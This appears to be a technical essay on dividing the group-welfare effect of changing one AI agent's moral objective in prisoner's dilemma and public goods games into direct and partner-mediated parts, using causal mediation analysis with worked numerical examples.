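# Direct and partner-mediated effects of changing one agent's moral objective in multi-agent games

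## Changing one agent's values in a game with others

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several agents each choose a move, and each agent's payoff depends on all of their choices. The standard assumption is that each agent tries to maximise its own payoff. An agent may also have a moral objective, which here means anything its designers tell or train it to pursue beyond its own payoff, such as the total earned by everyone or a duty to cooperate with cooperators. Changing one agent's objective can change the result for the whole group. Because the other agents may respond to the change, it is often unclear whose behaviour produced the new result.

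Suppose two programs play ten rounds of a game with each other. At first each maximises its own payoff, neither cooperates, and together they earn 2 points a round. An experimenter then changes one program's objective to the sum of both payoffs, and joint earnings rise to 6 points a round. Part of the rise comes from the changed program's new behaviour. Another part may come from the other program, which also began to cooperate even though its objective stayed the same.

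The treated agent is the program whose objective changes, a partner is any other player, and group welfare is the sum of all payoffs. The direct effect is the part of the change in group welfare that would remain if the partners kept making the moves they made under the old objective. The partner-mediated effect is the part that comes from partners moving differently because the treated agent's objective changed.

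### The games

The two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice for that round. The table lists the treated agent's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated agent cooperates** | 3 / 3 (group welfare 6) | 0 / 5 (group welfare 5) |
| **Treated agent defects** | 5 / 0 (group welfare 5) | 1 / 1 (group welfare 2) |

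In a single round, a player that cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever the other player does, because defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player that cares about the sum of both payoffs should always cooperate, because cooperating makes the sum 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects. This makes the game convenient for studying a change of values, since the best move is always different under the two objectives.

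In the rise from 2 to 6, the treated agent's switch to cooperation would have raised the pair's total from 2 to 5 if the partner had kept defecting. A switch by the partner alone would also have added 3 points. The two effects therefore overlap, and crediting the treated agent with 3 points and the partner with the remaining 1 is only one way to divide the rise. Any split has to assign this overlap, called the interaction, somewhere. If the partner keeps defecting, the treated agent's switch lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0 and raises the partner's from 1 to 5.

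Payoffs differ between studies. The game only requires that exploiting a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection, which pays more than being exploited. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1. With these payoffs, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating against a defector raises group welfare from 4 to 5, a gain of 1 compared with 3 in the table above. A welfare gain in points is therefore hard to interpret without the payoff table.

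The public goods game extends the same tension to larger groups. Each of N players starts with an endowment E and puts some amount c into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor a, which lies between 1 and N, and every player receives an equal share of it. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, write the payoff to player i as

p_i = E − c_i + a(c_1 + … + c_N)/N.

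A point in the pool returns only a/N points to the player who gave it, which is less than 1, so a selfish player gives nothing. The same point adds a − 1 to group welfare, so a player that maximises the total gives everything. Suppose four players hold 10 points each and the factor a is 2. If nobody contributes, the group has 40 points. If one player contributes all 10, that player ends with 5 and the other three with 15 each, for a total of 50. If all four contribute everything, the total is 80. One changed agent can therefore supply only a quarter of the possible gain, and the rest depends on its partners.

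Either game can run once or for many rounds. In a repeated game, the players see what happened in earlier rounds, so a partner can react to the treated agent's moves. The partner can't do this in a single simultaneous round.

### Three ways of changing an objective

The easiest way to change an agent's values is to write the objective into a language model's prompt before the game, which changes the model's input but not the model itself. The simulations in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) produced altruistic and selfish fishers this way, and those in *Even More Deception* (2026) gave objectives such as "benevolent" and "individualist" to players in a hidden-role game.

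When agents learn a game from scratch, the experimenter can change the reward, which is the number an agent is trained to increase. In work by Tennant and colleagues, the selfish learner's reward is its own payoff, and the utilitarian learner's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological learner, which follows a duty, loses points whenever it defects against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and its reward does not depend on the payoffs.

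The remaining way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, with the same selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards as it played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate solved games instead of using a reward signal. They wrote two utility functions, one purely self-interested and one that also includes a Kantian consideration of what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and solved the games for the best choices under each.

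Changing how the experimenter describes a game changes the agent's situation, which is different from changing its objective. Backmann's team described cooperation as honest reporting to a business partner or as respect for users' privacy, and gave their agents no explicit goals. All nine models cooperated more under these moral descriptions, with GPT-4o's cooperation rising from 20.1% to 68.1%. These results can't be used to measure the effect of changing an objective.

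### A new instruction is not yet a new motive

A model that starts to cooperate after being told to "maximise total welfare" may be choosing whatever raises the total, or it may have learned to associate such instructions with cooperative moves. In the second case, it would cooperate even where cooperation does harm. The prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict cooperation there.

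The shallower reading is worth taking seriously. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and changed the format of the persona (the character description in the prompt) while keeping its content matched. Cooperation by GPT-5.2 fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. If the rewrite had also mentioned values, that drop would have looked like a large effect of values. Both copies received the new format, so this isn't a change to one agent, but it shows how much the wording of a prompt can affect behavior. The effect was much smaller when Backmann's team paraphrased two of their game descriptions, which moved the cooperation scores of GPT-4o and Deepseek-R1 by 1.8 percentage points on average. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a format change differs from a paraphrase and sensitivity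 probably varies by model too.

Instructions can also strongly affect behavior without revealing any preference. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people whose attitudes to risk had been measured beforehand with models given a risk persona in every prompt. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper interprets the persona as "a strong policy prompt" rather than evidence of a stable attitude to risk. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to instructions about things other than risk.

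Instructions do not always produce the intended behaviour or outcome. In the board-game tests of *LUDOBENCH* (2026), telling Claude Haiku to play safely raised the rate at which it captured pieces instead of taking the safe move, from 66% to 88%. The instruction to be greedy worked best, perhaps because it gave a concrete goal (advance toward home) while the others named a style. If so, "maximise the sum of both players' points" would work better as a moral objective than "be a good person", although a board-game test is weak evidence for this. In the bargaining simulations of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents told to be greedy or selfless nearly always picked strategies that fitted the instruction, but the outcomes fell short of what greed or selflessness would imply.

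Unlike prompting, training leaves a lasting change in the model, but what the model learns can still be narrower than the objective. The Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated in almost every situation, including a coordination game in which defecting led to the higher total. It had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always increases total welfare, so it had no chance to learn the difference between cooperating and maximizing welfare. In the training prompt, the model was also told to get the highest possible score in points, although the reward was based on the joint total. When the team swapped the meanings of the two words that stood for the moves, the model's behaviour changed as well, a sign that it had tied its policy partly to the words themselves.

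The effect of moral training on behavior elsewhere seems to depend on the training game. According to *Pedagogical Games*, models trained with moral rewards on number-only games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings, but only if the games were repeated public goods games. Training on pairwise reciprocity games did not produce this transfer.

Researchers can still measure the effect of changing a prompt or a reward and divide it between the agents. But to attribute that effect to a change in values, they need at least a few wordings of the same objective and a game in which the objective calls for a different move.

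### Moves, policies and retraining

"Hold the partner fixed" can mean several things, and published work is loose about it.

The strictest version fixes the partner's moves. The experimenter can use a partner that always cooperates or always defects, or can record a partner's moves in one game and replay them in another. Because the partner's moves don't depend on what the treated agent does, any change in group welfare comes from the treated agent.

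A weaker version fixes the partner's policy, the rule that turns the history of the game into a move. Tit-for-tat, the classic example, cooperates in the opening round and then copies the other player's last move. Its moves can therefore change even though its rule is fixed. If the treated agent starts to cooperate, tit-for-tat cooperates one round later, and part of the resulting gain in welfare comes from the partner's response. Tit-for-tat is a scripted partner because its rule is written in advance, and more specifically a reactive script because the rule depends on earlier moves.

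A language model is an adaptive partner, but it is still a fixed policy in the same sense as tit-for-tat. It has no written rule and can comment on the history it reads, but its weights stay frozen during play, so the same prompt and history give the same probabilities for its next move. It can, however, respond to much more than tit-for-tat can. Before the tenth round of a prisoner's dilemma there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories. Tit-for-tat sorts them into two groups, by the opponent's last move, while a model may treat any two of them differently and may also respond to how the prompt is worded. Backmann's agents also write reflections after each round and read the recent ones later, which adds text to the history but doesn't change the policy.

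A learning partner is one whose rule itself changes as it retrains. The learners of Tennant and colleagues update their estimate of how good each move is after every one of 10,000 rounds, so the partner's final policy depends partly on the treated agent's objective. Learning does not guarantee a useful response, though. In their prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner ended up always defecting, whether the other learner was selfish or utilitarian. Group welfare was 4 a round with the selfish learner and 5 with the utilitarian one.

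The labels in the literature don't match these distinctions. The "static" opponents of Backmann and colleagues always cooperate or always defect, so their moves are fixed. Of the four "fixed" opponents of Ye and colleagues, one always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one plays tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat responds to the other player's moves, an average over the four includes some reaction by a partner.

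### What a partner can react to

The partner can react to what it is told about the treated agent's objective as well as to that agent's moves. If the partner's prompt includes the sentence "the other player wants to maximise your joint earnings", the partner may cooperate more, or it may conclude that it can safely defect. Either can happen before anyone moves. In a one-round simultaneous game, this information is the only way changing the treated agent's objective can affect the partner's move.

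Some experiments vary whether agents know each other's values. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) used repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with and without telling each agent whether the other had been assigned a cooperative or selfish personality. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated society of agents with four moral types, including universal agents, who help everyone, and kin-focused agents, who favour family. When types were visible, universal agents survived to the end in 4 of 8 runs and kin-focused agents in 6 of 8. When types were hidden, universal agents survived in 4 of 4 runs and kin-focused agents in 2 of 4. These are very few runs, and the change hid every agent's type at once, so the results don't show what disclosing one agent's values would do. They suggest that labels can matter alongside behaviour.

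An experimenter who wants to measure only the partner's reaction to the treated agent's moves should therefore keep that agent's objective out of the partner's prompt and leave the partner's own instructions unchanged. If both players get the new text, the partner may play differently because of its own prompt.

### Why the source of the gain matters

An agent is usually tested with one set of partners and deployed with another. In the earlier example, changing the agent's objective raised welfare by 4 points a round, from 2 to 6. The same change raises welfare by 3 points with a partner that always defects, but by only 1 with a partner that always cooperates, because welfare was already 5. Neither partner reacts to the change, so both gains are direct effects, and their size depends on what the partner was already doing.

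The partner-mediated effect is harder to generalize because it depends on the partners' whole policy. It can also be negative, for example when a partner cooperates only because the treated agent would otherwise retaliate. If the treated agent is changed to cooperate unconditionally, the partner can defect without retaliation, and the pair's total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

Results with learning agents differ on whether moral agents can get selfish ones to cooperate. In the pairwise prisoner's dilemmas above, no moral learner did so. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), which puts many types of learner into one population, reports that certain moral agents do steer selfish ones towards cooperation. The total gain from one of these settings alone would therefore give little basis for predicting the gain in the other.

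## How the effect on group welfare is divided

Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate event, called the mediator, and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancies. A trial that only compared women on the pill with women off it would show the net effect.

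When the treated agent's objective changes, the mediator is the partner's move.

### One round, four combinations

This example uses a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the group earns 6 points if both agents cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Before the round, the partner hears whether the treated agent's objective is selfish or moral. Both agents then move at the same time and independently. The treated agent cooperates with probability p, which is 0.2 under the selfish objective and 0.8 under the moral one. The partner cooperates with probability q, which is 0.3 if it hears "selfish" and 0.7 if it hears "moral". These probabilities are only illustrative.

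Because the moves are independent, both agents cooperate with probability pq and neither does with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Weighting each total by its probability gives the expected group welfare:

W = 6pq + 5[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq.

Most of the difficulty in this section comes from the last term, which is negative because the two agents' contributions overlap, as in the earlier example.

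| Expected group welfare | Partner hears "selfish" (q = 0.3) | Partner hears "moral" (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated agent is selfish (p = 0.2)** | 3.38 | 4.42 |
| **Treated agent is moral (p = 0.8)** | 4.82 | 5.38 |

If the partner always hears the truth about the treated agent, an experiment produces only the values 3.38 and 5.38. It produces the other two only if the partner has a false belief about that agent.

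### The definitions

Write 0 for the selfish objective and 1 for the moral one. M(0) and M(1) are the moves the partner makes on hearing each. W(a, m) is group welfare when the treated agent has objective a and the partner makes move m, and E stands for the average over many rounds. The total effect is then

TE = E[W(1, M(1))] − E[W(0, M(0))] = 5.38 − 3.38 = 2.00.

The natural direct effect is the direct effect defined earlier, with the partner still making the move M(0):

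NDE = E[W(1, M(0))] − E[W(0, M(0))] = 4.82 − 3.38 = 1.44.

The word "natural" means that the experimenter doesn't choose the partner's move. The definition goes back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). According to Robins and Richardson's *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), Robins and Greenland called it the pure direct effect and Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect.

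The natural indirect effect leaves the treated agent selfish and changes only the partner's move, to what it would have been under the moral objective:

NIE = E[W(0, M(1))] − E[W(0, M(0))] = 4.42 − 3.38 = 1.04.

Pearl illustrates the use of these two quantities with a firm and its competitor. If the firm is considering concealing a decision, it needs the natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. If it is considering bluffing the competitor into believing in a decision it hasn't carried out, it needs the natural indirect effect. In the game, secretly converting the treated agent raises group welfare by 1.44 points, and convincing its partner of a conversion that didn't happen raises it by 1.04.

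Together these come to 2.48, which is more than the total effect of 2.00. The difference is the interaction:

INT = E[W(1, M(1))] − E[W(1, M(0))] − E[W(0, M(1))] + E[W(0, M(0))] = −0.48.

The interaction comes entirely from the term −2pq. The treated agent's cooperation rises by 0.6 and the partner's by 0.4, so the interaction is −2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.48. If either agent's behaviour stayed the same, the interaction would be zero. The effect on group welfare is therefore the sum of three parts, 1.44 + 1.04 − 0.48 = 2.00.

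### Why the direct share is 72% or 48%

If the effect on group welfare is split into only a direct part and a mediated part, the size of each depends on which agent changes first. If the treated agent changes first, welfare rises from 3.38 to 4.82 and then to 5.38, so the direct part is 1.44 (72% of the total) and the mediated part is 0.56. If the partner changes first, welfare rises from 3.38 to 4.42 and then to 5.38, so the mediated part is 1.04 and the direct part is 0.96 (48% of the total).

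Both orders describe the same agents with the same probabilities, but an agent's increase in cooperation is worth less if that agent changes second. Each unit of increase in the treated agent's cooperation is worth 3 − 2q points, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. This is 2.4 points while the partner still cooperates at 0.3 and 1.6 points once it cooperates at 0.7. The treated agent's cooperation rises by 0.6 in either order, so the increase is worth 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 points if the treated agent changes first and 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 points if it changes second.

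*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) writes out both two-way splits and notes that they generally differ if the treatment and mediator interact. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from moral back to selfish. In the game, welfare falls from 5.38 to 4.82 when a moral agent's partner goes back to believing it is selfish, a change of −0.56, and 1.44 − (−0.56) = 2.00. The smaller mediated figure, 0.56, is therefore what the pair would lose if the partner stopped believing in a real conversion, while the larger, 1.04, is what it would gain if the partner started believing in a fake one. A researcher who knows which of these quantities matters doesn't need to choose an order arbitrarily.

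Without such a question, one compromise is to average the two orders, which gives 1.20 direct and 0.80 mediated. This average is an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that credits each contributor with its average contribution over all possible orders. It treats the two agents alike, and the parts add up to the total. It does this by giving each agent half of the interaction, but nothing in the data supports an equal division over any other.

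Another game shows how much information the average can leave out. Suppose the pair earns 6 points if both cooperate and 2 otherwise, so W = 2 + 4pq. With the same probabilities, welfare rises from 2.24 to 4.24, again a total effect of 2.00. Here the interaction is positive, because one agent's cooperation raises welfare only if the other also cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Game that needs both to cooperate |
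|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Direct effect, treated agent first | 1.44 (72%) | 0.72 (36%) |
| Direct effect, partner first | 0.96 (48%) | 1.68 (84%) |
| Interaction | −0.48 | 0.96 |
| Average direct effect | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Average mediated effect | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averages are identical in the two games, but a moral agent whose partners don't know about its new objective would add 1.44 points in one and 0.72 in the other. Someone who looked only at the average when deciding whether to deploy that agent would miss this difference.

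In some games, order doesn't affect the split between the direct and mediated effects. With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, W = 4 + p + q, so the direct effect is 0.6 and the mediated effect is 0.4. Order doesn't matter in the public goods game either, because the value of a contribution doesn't depend on what the others give. A researcher who mainly wants a split that doesn't depend on order could pick one of these games, as long as the outcome is total welfare and not, for example, the payoff of the worst-off player.

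Percentages are also hard to interpret when the parts have opposite signs. Suppose the partner takes advantage of the moral agent and stops cooperating altogether on hearing "moral". Welfare then rises by only 1.02, from 3.38 to 4.40, but the natural direct effect is still 1.44, which is 141% of the total effect. Reporting all four welfare values in points is safer, because a reader can work out any of these splits from them.

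### The direct effect beside a script

The experimenter can also choose the partner's move instead of leaving it to the partner. This gives the controlled direct effect, which depends on the chosen move m:

CDE(m) = E[W(1, m)] − E[W(0, m)].

Changing the treated agent's objective raises group welfare by 1.8 (from 2.6 to 4.4) when its partner always defects, but by only 0.6 (from 5.2 to 5.8) when its partner always cooperates. The direct effect here is three times as large with one script as with the other, so a study that measures it with a single scripted partner also needs to report the script.

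In Pearl's example, a drug works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when a doctor treats him with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because he would take no aspirin without treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if the doctor gives him aspirin regardless. Similarly, in the game that needs both players to cooperate, a moral objective adds nothing when the partner always defects and 2.4 points when the partner always cooperates.

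Pearl shows that in simple cases like this one, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the mediator takes each value under the old treatment. The partner defects 70% of the time when it hears "selfish", so the natural direct effect is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.44. Using the partner's behaviour after it hears "moral" gives the direct effect in the other order, 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.96. Two scripts and a record of the adaptive partner's cooperation rates are therefore enough to calculate both figures, provided that the independence assumption discussed below holds.

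There is no controlled indirect effect. An experimenter can block the partner's reaction by fixing the partner's move but, as Pearl points out, can't block the direct route by fixing a variable. Subtracting the effect measured with a scripted partner from the total effect measured with an adaptive one doesn't isolate the partner's reaction, because the difference depends on the script. With a constant defector it is 2.00 − 1.80 = 0.20, which would suggest that the reaction hardly matters, but with a constant cooperator it is 1.40.

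VanderWeele's four-way decomposition shows what is in that difference. In the general form given in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, it starts from the controlled direct effect at some reference move m* and adds three terms:

- The reference interaction, E[W(1, M(0))] − E[W(0, M(0))] − CDE(m*), corrects for the fact that the partner didn't always play m* under the old objective.
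- The mediated interaction is the −0.48 from above, which exists only because both agents changed.
- The pure indirect effect is the same as the natural indirect effect, 1.04.

| Component | m* = defect | m* = cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Reference interaction | −0.36 | 0.84 |
| Mediated interaction | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1.04 | 1.04 |
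| Total effect | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The choice of script moves points between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, but their sum is always 1.44 and nothing else in the table changes. The misleading difference of 0.20 is the sum of a reaction worth 1.04 points and two negative interaction terms. The reference interaction is not part of any reaction, since it depends on what the partner was already doing.

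### Two worlds that never occur together

The natural direct effect relies on the value 4.82, which combines a moral agent with the partner's response to a selfish one. This combination never occurs in an experiment that doesn't deceive the partner. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising only the treatment can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each subject receives both treatments in turn. Adjusting for the mediator, for example by comparing only the rounds in which the partner happened to cooperate, can also bias the estimate, because those rounds may differ from the rest in other ways.

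The figure of 4.82 comes from the formula for W, which assumes that the moves are independent. Pearl's general condition is that W(1, m) is independent of M(0) for every move m, possibly after adjusting for recorded background factors. This independence is called "cross-world" because W(1, m) belongs to a world with a moral agent and M(0) to a world with a selfish one.

The condition can fail undetectably. Suppose the game has two descriptions, each used in half of the rounds, and nobody records which description was used in each round.

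| Probability of cooperating | Description A | Description B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish treated agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moral treated agent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Partner that hears "selfish" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Partner that hears "moral" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The averages are the same as before. Honest rounds still give 3.38 and 5.38 points, the two agents' moves are still uncorrelated in both kinds of honest round, and the scripts still give 1.8 and 0.6. But pairing a moral agent with a partner that hears "selfish" now gives 5.6 points under description A and 3.8 under description B, an average of 4.70 instead of 4.82. The natural direct effect is therefore 1.32 instead of 1.44. The description that makes the moral agent more cooperative also makes the partner more cooperative after it hears "selfish", but no honest round pairs a moral agent with a partner that hears "selfish".

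The main objection to natural effects concerns the assumption of cross-world independence. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), critics complain that no experiment can enforce this assumption, so nobody can falsify it, and the issue has roughly divided the field into sceptics and advocates. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) repeats the complaint, so the dispute is still open. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, add that background knowledge rarely helps to justify the assumption.

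One response is to drop the assumption and accept a range. If a researcher knows only that the moral agent cooperates 80% of the time and that the partner cooperates 30% of the time when it hears "selfish", the two would cooperate together in 10% to 30% of rounds. The natural direct effect then lies between 1.32 and 1.72, or 66% to 86% of the total effect. Andrews and Didelez review bounds of this sort, and Robins and Richardson find that they can be quite informative. In this example they are at least narrow enough to show that a secret conversion would produce most of the total effect.

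A range is unnecessary if someone can produce the missing combination. To do this with human subjects, Robins and Richardson explain, a researcher would have to withhold the treatment, record the mediator, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", and then give the treatment while forcing the mediator to its recorded value. This usually can't be done with people, and it certainly can't be done when the outcome is death.

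They also describe a way to avoid going back in time by splitting the treatment into two components. Suppose the nicotine in cigarettes causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins cause them without affecting blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then expose smokers to the direct effect of smoking while leaving their blood pressure as if they didn't smoke. A trial could test this combination, which had seemed to require two worlds at once. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* calls the resulting effects separable effects and notes that they require independence only within a single world.

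The effect is easy to divide in a one-round game. The treated agent's objective appears in its own prompt and in the sentence that describes it to the partner. Normally the two agree, but an experimenter can give the treated agent the moral objective and tell the partner "selfish". The partner receives exactly the same text as in an honest selfish round, so it cannot detect the mismatch. The treated agent must not learn what the partner was told, or its own behaviour may change too. If the experimenter keeps the mix of descriptions the same, the average welfare of these rounds is the disputed value, either 4.82 or 4.70, and obtaining it requires no assumption about cross-world independence.

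The experimenter can also return a software subject to its earlier state. For a language model with frozen weights, this only takes a fresh copy with the original prompt. Researchers already use mixed combinations inside single models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) holds the output of one internal component at the value it took on an altered prompt, while the rest of the model processes the normal prompt. The game is arguably the easier case, because altering a component may put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, whereas the misinformed partner reads a prompt that it would also get in an honest round.

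"The move the partner would have made" can be ambiguous, because language models usually sample their answers and the same prompt can lead to different moves. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti draw the mediator at random from its distribution under the old treatment. Robins and Richardson, responding to a 2006 version of that paper, argue that this is a different quantity with the same name. For average welfare in the one-round game, the two quantities are equal as long as the fresh move comes from the same model, description and announcement, because the agents' random draws then have nothing else in common.

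So the objection is much weaker for software agents in this setting. Running the mixed combinations gives measured values of 4.82 and 4.42, and therefore a measured interaction of −0.48. The problem of order remains, however, because the analyst must still choose whether to credit the interaction to the treated agent or the partner.

The effect is also harder to split when the partner can observe more than an announcement. Suppose the treated agent sends a message before the moves, and the message influences both players. Robins and Richardson explain that when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, ordinary data don't determine the natural direct effect, even under Pearl's cross-world independence assumption. An experimenter who runs the mixed combination must decide whether the partner sees the selfish agent's message or the moral agent's. The partner may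 guess the objective that the announcement was meant to hide if shown the moral agent's message, but using the selfish agent's message leaves out part of the treated agent's new behaviour.

In a repeated game, every move also gives the partner information. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, changing an action changes the history behind later decisions, so the partner's original moves may no longer fit the game. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) extends mediation analysis to decisions over many steps by defining the part of an action's effect that spreads through a chosen set of other agents. That effect starts from a single action, whereas a new objective can change every action the treated agent takes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) traces how effects pass through both the agents and the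 states of their environment.

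## Repeated games, where each player keeps reacting to the other

A one-round game has only four combinations to measure, because each player moves once without seeing the other's move. In a ten-round game, the partner's third move may respond to the treated agent's second move, which may have responded to the partner's first. The definitions of the direct and partner-mediated effects still apply, but it is harder to tell which moves come from the treated agent's new objective and which from the partner's reaction.

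### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where the pair earns 6 points in a round if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The treated agent always defects if it is selfish and always cooperates if it is moral.

With the selfish agent, the pair earns 5 points in the first round, because tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 23. With the moral agent, both players cooperate in every round and earn a combined 60 points, so the total effect is 37 points.

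To find the direct effect, the experimenter replays the partner's moves from the selfish game, one cooperation followed by nine defections. When the moral agent plays against this recording, the pair earns 6 points in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, or 51 in total. In the opposite replay, the selfish agent defects ten times against the partner's ten cooperations from the moral game, and the pair earns 50 points.

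| Group welfare over ten rounds | Partner's moves from the selfish game | Partner's moves from the moral game |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated agent always defects** | 23 | 50 |
| **Treated agent always cooperates** | 51 | 60 |

The direct effect is 28 points and the mediated effect is 9 if the treated agent changes first, but 10 and 27 if the partner changes first. The interaction is −18, or −2 for each of the nine rounds in which both players' moves change. The first round is not one of these because the partner's opening move is the same in both games.

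Tit-for-tat follows the same script in both games, yet its reaction accounts for 9 or 27 of the 37 points. Using a scripted partner therefore removes mediation only if the script ignores the history.

The mediated share of the effect also grows with the length of the game. Over n rounds against tit-for-tat, the total effect is 4n − 3 points. The mediated part is n − 1 points if the treated agent changes first and 3(n − 1) if the partner does. As n grows, these approach a quarter and three quarters of the total.

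### When the treated agent reacts as well

Neither of the treated agent's policies above responds to the partner's moves, but most moral agents would. For example, a duty not to defect against a cooperator, as in the deontological reward of Tennant and colleagues, still allows the agent to defect against a defector, so tit-for-tat satisfies it.

Suppose the moral agent plays tit-for-tat instead of always cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so the moral game still produces 60 points, and the selfish game still produces 23. An observer who saw only these two games could not tell this example from the previous one.

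However, the result of the replay now depends on how it is run. The experimenter can replay both players, setting the treated agent's ten cooperations from the moral game against the partner's recording from the selfish game. The pair then earns 51 points, as before. Or the experimenter can run the moral agent live against the partner's recording. The agent cooperates in the first two rounds, sees that the partner has defected, and defects for the remaining eight. The pair then earns 6 + 5 + 8 × 2 = 27 points. The direct effect is 28 points by the first method and 4 by the second.

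The gap of 24 points comes from eight cooperative moves that the treated agent makes only because the partner is cooperating. They are the treated agent's own moves, but they are also a consequence of the partner's reaction. The 37 points can therefore be divided into three parts:

- The new rule adds 4 points while the partner's moves stay as they were.
- The treated agent's replies to the partner's changed moves add 24.
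- The partner's changed moves themselves add 9.

The natural direct effect, as defined in the previous section, is the 4 points, because it changes the objective, holds the partner's moves fixed and lets everything else follow. This figure is relevant to someone who plans to place the moral agent among partners that will keep defecting. The 28-point figure is relevant to working out whose moves produced the welfare. Both figures are legitimate, but a reported "direct effect" could be either one unless the report states whether the treated agent could react to the partner's fixed moves.

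### The recanting witness

The examples so far use agents whose moves are deterministic. Random moves, which are usual with language models, create a further problem.

In a two-round game against a tit-for-tat partner, the treated agent chooses its first move at random and repeats it in the second round. It cooperates with probability 0.2 under the selfish objective and 0.6 under the moral one. The partner cooperates in the first round and copies the treated agent's first move in the second. Expected welfare over the two rounds is 8.0 points with the selfish agent and 10.0 with the moral one, so the total effect is 2.0 points.

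To find the mediated part with the partner changing first, the experimenter needs the welfare that results when the treated agent makes its selfish moves and the partner makes the moves it would have made in the moral game. In the second round, the treated agent repeats the first move it made under the selfish objective, while the partner copies the first move that the treated agent would have made under the moral objective. The result depends on how often both of these first moves are cooperative. Call that probability x. Expected welfare in the second round is then

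2 + 3(0.2) + 3(0.6) − 2x = 4.4 − 2x.

The two cooperation rates only narrow x to between 0 and 0.2. It is 0.2 if every agent that cooperates when selfish would also cooperate when moral, and 0 if the moral objective would make exactly those agents defect. The second round of an honest selfish game is worth 2.8 points, so the mediated effect is between 1.2 and 1.6, or 60% to 80% of the total.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) describe the general problem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. A path-specific effect is the effect of a cause along chosen causal routes, with the other routes held as they would be without the cause. The problem arises when the cause influences an intermediate variable that influences the outcome along both a chosen route and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues call this variable a recanting witness, because it has to take its value with the cause on one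 route and its value without the cause on the other. In the two-round game, the witness is the treated agent's first move, which has to count as moral when it affects the partner's reply and as selfish when it affects the treated agent's own second move. In a longer game, every early move by the treated agent that both players can see creates the same problem.

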